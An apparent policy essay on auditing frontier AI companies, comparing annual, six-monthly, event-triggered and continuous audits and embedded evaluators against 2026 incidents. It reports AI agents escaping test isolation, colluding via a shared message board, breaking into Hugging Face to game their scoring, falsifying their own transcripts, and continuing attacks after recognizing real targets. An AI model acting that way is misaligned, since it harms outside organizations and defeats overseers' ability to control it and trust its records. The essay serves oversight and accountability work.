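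A recent test at OpenAI suggests that this work is necessary. METR reported on October 22, 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehavior, and found several new vulnerabilities. An auditor who had accepted that system's daily output would have relied on a monitor that agents might be able to evade.

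### Evidence from internal auditors

A developer could give much of the daily work to an internal audit team. Internal auditors work for the company but report directly to its board, and in principle they can see everything. AT&T built its system for a team like this. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, such teams are standard in banks and listed companies, but there is little evidence that assurance at frontier developers yet covers the whole organization or compliance with safety frameworks.

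The team could be in-house, outsourced, or a mixture in which an internal head of audit hires outside specialists. The mixture seems the most practical for a frontier developer, because permanent staff could handle the most sensitive records and the specialists could supply skills in biology or hacking that the company wouldn't want to take away from its research teams. The EU Code of Practice already requires developers to make their board or an equivalent body responsible for assurance about risk management, but lets them decide who does the work.

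An outside auditor could use the internal audit team's results as evidence without relying on them entirely. If the team had investigated 70 exceptions in a year, the outside auditor might repeat ten randomly chosen investigations and read the files on the rest. If the team had wrongly closed two of those ten, the outside auditor would have good reason to repeat the other 60.

METR's reviews of Anthropic give some idea of how this works. For a pilot risk report in 2025, METR received an unredacted draft review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team and interviewed key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists another draft internal review among its evidence, along with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report and answers to more than two dozen questions. An internal review like this can save outsiders weeks, since it shows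 them where the company's own skeptics found the argument weak. But outsiders need the original draft, because a review loses its main value if managers soften it first.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and OpenAI promised a similar arrangement. Anthropic announced its version on October 15. Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI had not yet carried out its promise at the time, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

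Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator:

| Tier | Example | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio | Enough for one narrow review | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | None announced | More information | Doesn't need approval, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Third | METR | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and is in talks with Hugging Face.

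METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). This is a large improvement on METR's early work with GPT-4 and Claude, which *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes as informal pilots under nondisclosure agreements, in which METR had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found.

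The publication terms were hard to agree on. Reuters reported, via CNA, that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, and that Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and disclose any limits on access.

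The METR team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak, since evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic will generally try to share these details, after internal approval, when a risk assessment really needs them; an evaluator would have to know enough to ask for them.

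Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't ask its examiners to leave, while METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. The two arrangements also differ in staffing. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the internal documents.

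Six evaluators could still find out things that the matching software can't detect. They might hear over lunch that a team has started using an unannounced model, or notice that nobody in a meeting wants to mention a bad test result. The software could compare every deployment with its approval, a task that would be a poor use of the evaluators' time. A developer that had both would get more from each, because the evaluators could look into the exceptions the software found and tell the auditor which rules were missing.

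The arrangement isn't an attestation, because METR hasn't agreed to measure Anthropic against fixed criteria for a stated period. If METR doesn't mention a rule, a customer shouldn't take that as a finding that Anthropic followed the rule.

Constant access also doesn't guarantee quick publication. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report on October 20 and November 5. Anthropic launched four more sets of models between the end of August and November 5, then launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 four days later. METR probably began these reviews before its staff moved in, so later ones may be faster.

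### False alarms

Suppose an auditor runs 200 automatic checks a day, and each has a 0.1% chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong. The expected number of false alarms in a year is:

200 × 365 × 0.001 = 73

Seventy-three false alarms a year is one every five days. If the developer also committed four real breaches that year and the software caught them all, only four of the 77 alarms, or about 5%, would be real. An investigator who has closed thirty false alarms in a row might check the next one less carefully. If each false alarm put a certificate under review for two days, customers could see a warning for up to 146 days a year.

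The number of false alarms is very sensitive to the error rate. At 1%, there would be 730 a year, or two a day. Matching hashes should produce few errors once the rule is right, but tests of behavior will produce more because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

Repeating a failed test would help with random errors. If the two runs were independent, both would give a false alarm only once in a million times, and the yearly total of false alarms would fall from 73 to less than one. Repeating the test wouldn't help with a broken log, which would still be broken five minutes later. It can also hide real problems. A filter that fails on one attempt in twenty will usually pass the second test, although an attacker can keep trying until it fails.

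### Who controls the records?

A missing record is more dangerous than a false alarm, because it triggers no alert. In the June example, the servers reported which models they had loaded. If staff ran another model on servers that weren't connected to the system, the software would have nothing to match and every check would pass. A cryptographic signature shows who signed a record and that nobody has changed it since, but the record might already have been false when it was signed.

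The auditor therefore needs evidence from other sources. Brundage and colleagues suggest accounting for the company's computing power, sampling logs at random, comparing public documents with private ones, and giving employees a protected way to report concerns, perhaps with a reward. They want the auditor to draw an unfavorable conclusion if the company refuses access without a good reason.

Daily behavior tests have a similar weakness, because a developer that recognized the auditor's requests could send them to a version with stricter filters. The auditor could make this harder by using ordinary customer accounts and changing some of the questions every day. Both precautions take little effort, but changing the questions makes it harder to compare results from one day to the next.

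### When the auditor becomes part of the operation

An auditor that monitors a company all year can easily start to run part of it. Suppose the auditor's software catches three wrong settings in its first month, and in the second month the developer's engineers switch off their own daily check because the auditor's is better. The auditor's software is now one of the developer's controls. At the end of the year, the auditor has to give an opinion on whether those controls worked, which means assessing its own work.

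The problem is worse if the software can block a launch. The audit would be more powerful, but the auditor would share responsibility for every release and face the same pressure as the staff when a launch was running late. It would be safer if the auditor's software could only read records and the developer maintained its own checks. The auditor could then report the three wrong settings as evidence that those checks were weak.

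Embedded evaluators face a social version of this problem. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues, which improves the team's access but makes it harder for them to keep their distance. Lilian Edwards's warning about "cultural capture" applies most strongly to evaluators who work in the developer's offices. Moving evaluators to another developer every year or so would help, though each new team would need time to learn how the company works, and developers would worry more about their secrets.

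### Security and cost

A permanent connection to a developer's systems also creates an opportunity for thieves. METR limits this risk by requiring phishing-resistant logins, restricting most services to approved devices, controlling which programs can run on its computers, and showing researchers only the transcripts they are authorized to see, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Its team at Anthropic also works separately from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work, according to Clubic.

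The auditor can do much of the automatic work without very valuable data. Hashes, signatures and timestamps are enough to check approvals, and someone who stole them couldn't reconstruct the model. Test results are more sensitive, since a list of requests that get past a filter would help an attacker. The auditor could examine test results in a secure room at the developer's offices and take away only the conclusions.

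The cost would depend more on people than on software. If each of the 73 false alarms took half a day to investigate, they would take about 37 working days a year. If two people spent three weeks on a new approval for each of six top models, the approvals would take 180 working days. At a hypothetical rate of $3,000 a day, the alarms would cost about $110,000 and the approvals $540,000. These figures exclude the cost of building the system and the yearly work on governance. If the developer released models twice as often, the approvals would cost twice as much, but the cost of false alarms would hardly change.

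## When would each kind of audit have reported the failures of 2026?

An audit of calendar year 2026, published on April 30, 2027, would have reported that year's best-known failures seven months to a year after they happened. A continuous audit could have flagged them on the first day, but only if someone had already written a rule that would detect them. In at least two of the four cases below, most of the delay came before the company noticed the failure, and a reporting deadline could not have started until then.

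### What happened, and who knew when

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure their full ability, and believed the test computers were cut off from the internet. Between July 11 and 13, agents from these tests broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but didn't know whose, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

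People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier. In late May, according to an OpenAI technical report, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken over a shared internal service. They repaired it, testing resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The models' behavior was also at fault, because many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway.

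Anthropic's breaches began in April, but nobody noticed them until OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company started its search on July 23 and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day it had found six runs in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, at three organizations in all. It contacted the organizations on July 27 and told the public on July 30. Neither of the two it reached had detected the break-in.

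These tests involved an outside partner, Irregular. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, computers that both believed were offline had internet access, and Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems mostly right, but Opus 4.7 continued its attack in all four of its runs after recognizing that the target was real. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. Only an unreleased research model stopped when it realized its target was real.

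On June 18, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reported this to the government 84 days later, on September 10, but may have known long before then. Both the agent's behavior and the controls that should have stopped it were probably at fault.

In the fourth case, the company's control caught a fault in the model's behavior before launch. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it in September because, in internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorized to do, according to Reuters. The Wall Street Journal made this public on September 28.

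### The reporting dates

The bottom four rows of the table are hypothetical, except for the August 26 date. They rest on these assumptions:

- The six-monthly reports cover January to June and July to December, and each comes out one month after its period ends.
- An event-triggered review starts when the company learns of an incident and takes 37 days. That is the time from July 20, when OpenAI recognized its own agents, to August 26, when METR and Redwood Research published their investigation.
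- The dates for continuous auditing are those of the first alarm to the auditor, if someone had written a suitable rule.

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three breaches | Medicare portal | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It happened | July 11–13 | From April | June 18 | September |
| The company knew | July 20 | July 24 | By September 10 | September |
| The public knew | July 16 (the attack), July 21 (OpenAI's role) | July 30 | September 10 or later | September 28 |
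| Where the fault lay | Both | Mainly a company control | Probably both | The model's behavior |
| *Hypothetical:* calendar-year audit | April 30, 2027 | April 30, 2027 | April 30, 2027 | April 30, 2027 |
| *Hypothetical:* six-monthly report | January 31, 2027 | July 31, 2026 | July 31, 2026, at best | January 31, 2027 |
| *Hypothetical:* event-triggered review | August 26, 2026 (real) | August 30, 2026 | October 17, 2026, or earlier | Probably never |
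| *Hypothetical:* continuous auditing | May 26, 2026 | April 2026 | June 18, 2026 | September 2026 |

The six-monthly dates depend heavily on luck. Anthropic found its breaches a week before the report on January to June was due. At least the earliest of them showed a weakness that already existed on June 30, so the auditor would have had to consider it before signing. The report would then have come out one day after Anthropic's own announcement. But Anthropic was looking only because OpenAI had made an announcement that week. If Anthropic had started looking in August, the auditor would probably have missed the breaches, and the next report wasn't due until January 31, 2027. The Medicare date similarly depends on whether OpenAI or the auditor had found the access by July.

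In the Hugging Face case, a report covering January to June could have mentioned the May and June warnings, but it would have come out 18 days after the attack ended.

A slow auditor would also remove much of the benefit of reporting twice a year. With a four-month lag, the report on July to December would come out on April 30, 2027, the same day as the yearly audit.

August 30 is an optimistic date for a review of Anthropic's breaches. Anthropic was already discussing an independent review with METR when it disclosed the breaches, and about a month later it was still planning one.

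GPT-6.1 Astra might never have triggered a review, because shelving a model isn't a release, a major change or an incident. If a failed test also counted as a trigger, a review that began on September 28 would have reported on November 4.

### Rules that nobody had written

The dates for continuous auditing are the most generous in the table, because they hold only if the auditor knew what to look for. The software in the earlier example matched every deployment with an approval. If "deployment" meant release to customers, it would not have flagged the agents' intrusion into Hugging Face or Anthropic's breaches, because the models were in training or testing.

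Checking who had access wouldn't have helped much either. OpenAI had given its agents a shared login to an internal service so that they could install software. At first the agents used that login to leave notes for one another, without breaking into anything, so software that compared the access log with a list of authorized users would have flagged nothing. Someone would have needed to write a rule against agents leaving each other messages there, which few people would have thought to do before May.

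A rule that an offline test computer must never contact the outside world would have worked better than a rule against particular methods of contact. OpenAI closed one route to the internet in early July, and its agents soon found another. The broader rule would have covered both routes and triggered an alarm by May 26, when agents first got around the internet block, 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face.

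The same rule could have caught Anthropic's first breach in April if the auditor's software had also covered the environment Irregular supplied. An auditor who excluded suppliers, as METR's own auditor excluded Amazon, would have missed it.

The Medicare case is harder because a rule against contacting the outside world can't apply to an agent that is allowed to browse the web. A workable rule would have to separate permitted sites from forbidden ones. A ban on all government sites would raise a false alarm whenever an agent looked up a tax form.

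Someone also has to act on the alarm. OpenAI received an alert on June 27, two weeks before the attack, and the responders found that agents were using the internal service as a message board. But the leaders who handled the July 5 outage didn't know about the message board or grasp its importance. A continuous audit would also have sent the June alert to an outsider, who might have asked why the test was still running.

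OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the company's current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In July, OpenAI's monitors covered many of its main training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the claim is weak evidence of what the July version would have caught.

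### The METR and Redwood investigation

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was an event-triggered review, and it gives some idea of what such a review can do in a few weeks. Two METR employees and one from Redwood carried it out and published one report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

They reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29, nine days after OpenAI had recognized its agents. The agreement listed seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI chose the dates in scope and added the question of whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the behavior. As usual, METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, which is within the estimated price range of a whole AAL-1 audit.

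The investigators were due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits, mainly because of gaps in the data. They started with about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's reasoning and actions. By the second visit they had about 285, and worked out that these contained only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI checked, put the share at roughly 30%, and supplied a much larger set for the third visit. The final set of about 1,300 transcripts covered just over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

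About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring software, which they expected to check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version of the software had no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores. The investigators found that a few agents had briefly considered alerting a human, but they found no agent that had done so.

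The most worrying finding for auditors came from the third visit. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of their own records, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. The investigators found only small experiments of this kind, but couldn't rule out better-hidden cases. A continuous audit that relied on such records could therefore be checking false information. If the review had ended after two days, as planned, people outside OpenAI might not have known about the falsification.

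OpenAI, METR and Redwood agreed that the review would not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the security breach went or how well OpenAI responded. The investigators could explain what the models did, but they gave no opinion on the company's controls, which would be an auditor's main subject. For those controls, the public has only OpenAI's own account, which METR didn't see before publication or try to confirm.

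The scope also covered only June 26 to July 13. That period began a month after the internal team first noticed something wrong and ended six days before agents from another unreleased model gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. That model belonged to the same family as GPT-6 Astra, though its later training was different. METR published eight days before OpenAI launched Astra, and customers might have wanted an independent assessment of such a closely related model.

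OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR states that, apart from removals noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also admits that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Any auditor that relies on companies to invite it to investigate future incidents is under the same pressure.

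The investigators had so much to read that they left most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught the model making several errors and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They probably had no practical alternative, since they had only six days.

METR had earlier proposed a much fuller investigation, which would trace misbehavior back to a model's training and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower inquiry could provide basic facts sooner. The Hugging Face review was narrow but still took four weeks from agreement to publication. Writing, feedback and redactions took up the last ten days, after the investigators had left OpenAI's offices.

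### Is incident reporting the better tool?

One objection to this comparison is that nobody should expect an audit to be fast. Companies should report incidents as soon as they learn of them, and the annual auditor should look for weak controls before they cause incidents.

OpenAI went public one day after it recognized the agents as its own, and Anthropic did so six days after it found its breaches. Neither a six-monthly report nor an event-triggered review would have reported the failures sooner. OpenAI's announcement also led Anthropic, within three days, to find breaches that had been in its own records since April.

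But a company can report only what it has noticed. A legal deadline, such as Illinois's 72 hours, starts when the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred, so it wouldn't have shortened the three months in which Anthropic knew nothing. It also wouldn't cover an alert that staff had wrongly dismissed, like the one on June 27.

The second part is harder to judge. An audit of 2025, published on April 30, 2026, would have come out 72 days before the attack on Hugging Face. If the auditor had compared a list of everything OpenAI's models were doing with a list of what its monitors covered, it might have noticed the tests missing from the second list. It could also have asked staff who had the authority to stop a test. OpenAI wrote clearer rules on this after the attack. For the most severe alerts, it now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes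 that the alert is false.

At Anthropic, reading old test records would have been a poor way to find the problem. Only six of the 141,006 runs involved a break-in, so an auditor who read 1,000 of them at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. Testing the control itself would have taken much less work, because anyone who tried to open a web page from one of the affected computers would have discovered the open connection at once.

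A real auditor might well not have done any of this. A compliance auditor checks whether the developer kept the commitments in its framework, and those might not include monitoring its test computers. The isolation may also have been good enough for the models of 2025. OpenAI's agents got out partly through previously unknown software flaws, which no auditor could be expected to find.

METR's first company-wide exercise was a periodic review that gave a warning in time. On May 19, METR published its warning about rogue deployments, a week before OpenAI's agents got around the internet block. But the warning was a general conclusion about four companies, and an engineer at OpenAI couldn't have learned from it which setting to change.

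A yearly auditor can also check the incident reports. For 2026, the auditor could ask OpenAI for every security alert that involved a model, then find out who closed each one and why. The list would include the June 27 alert, even though it didn't lead to an incident report at the time. The findings would come too late to help Hugging Face, but staff who knew an outsider would read their reasons might be slower to let the next test continue.

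GPT-6.1 Astra would probably never appear in an incident report, because the model stayed inside the company and harmed nobody. The public knows about it only because a newspaper reported it. An auditor could confirm that the tests stopped the launch, which would be some of the best available evidence that OpenAI's release gate works.
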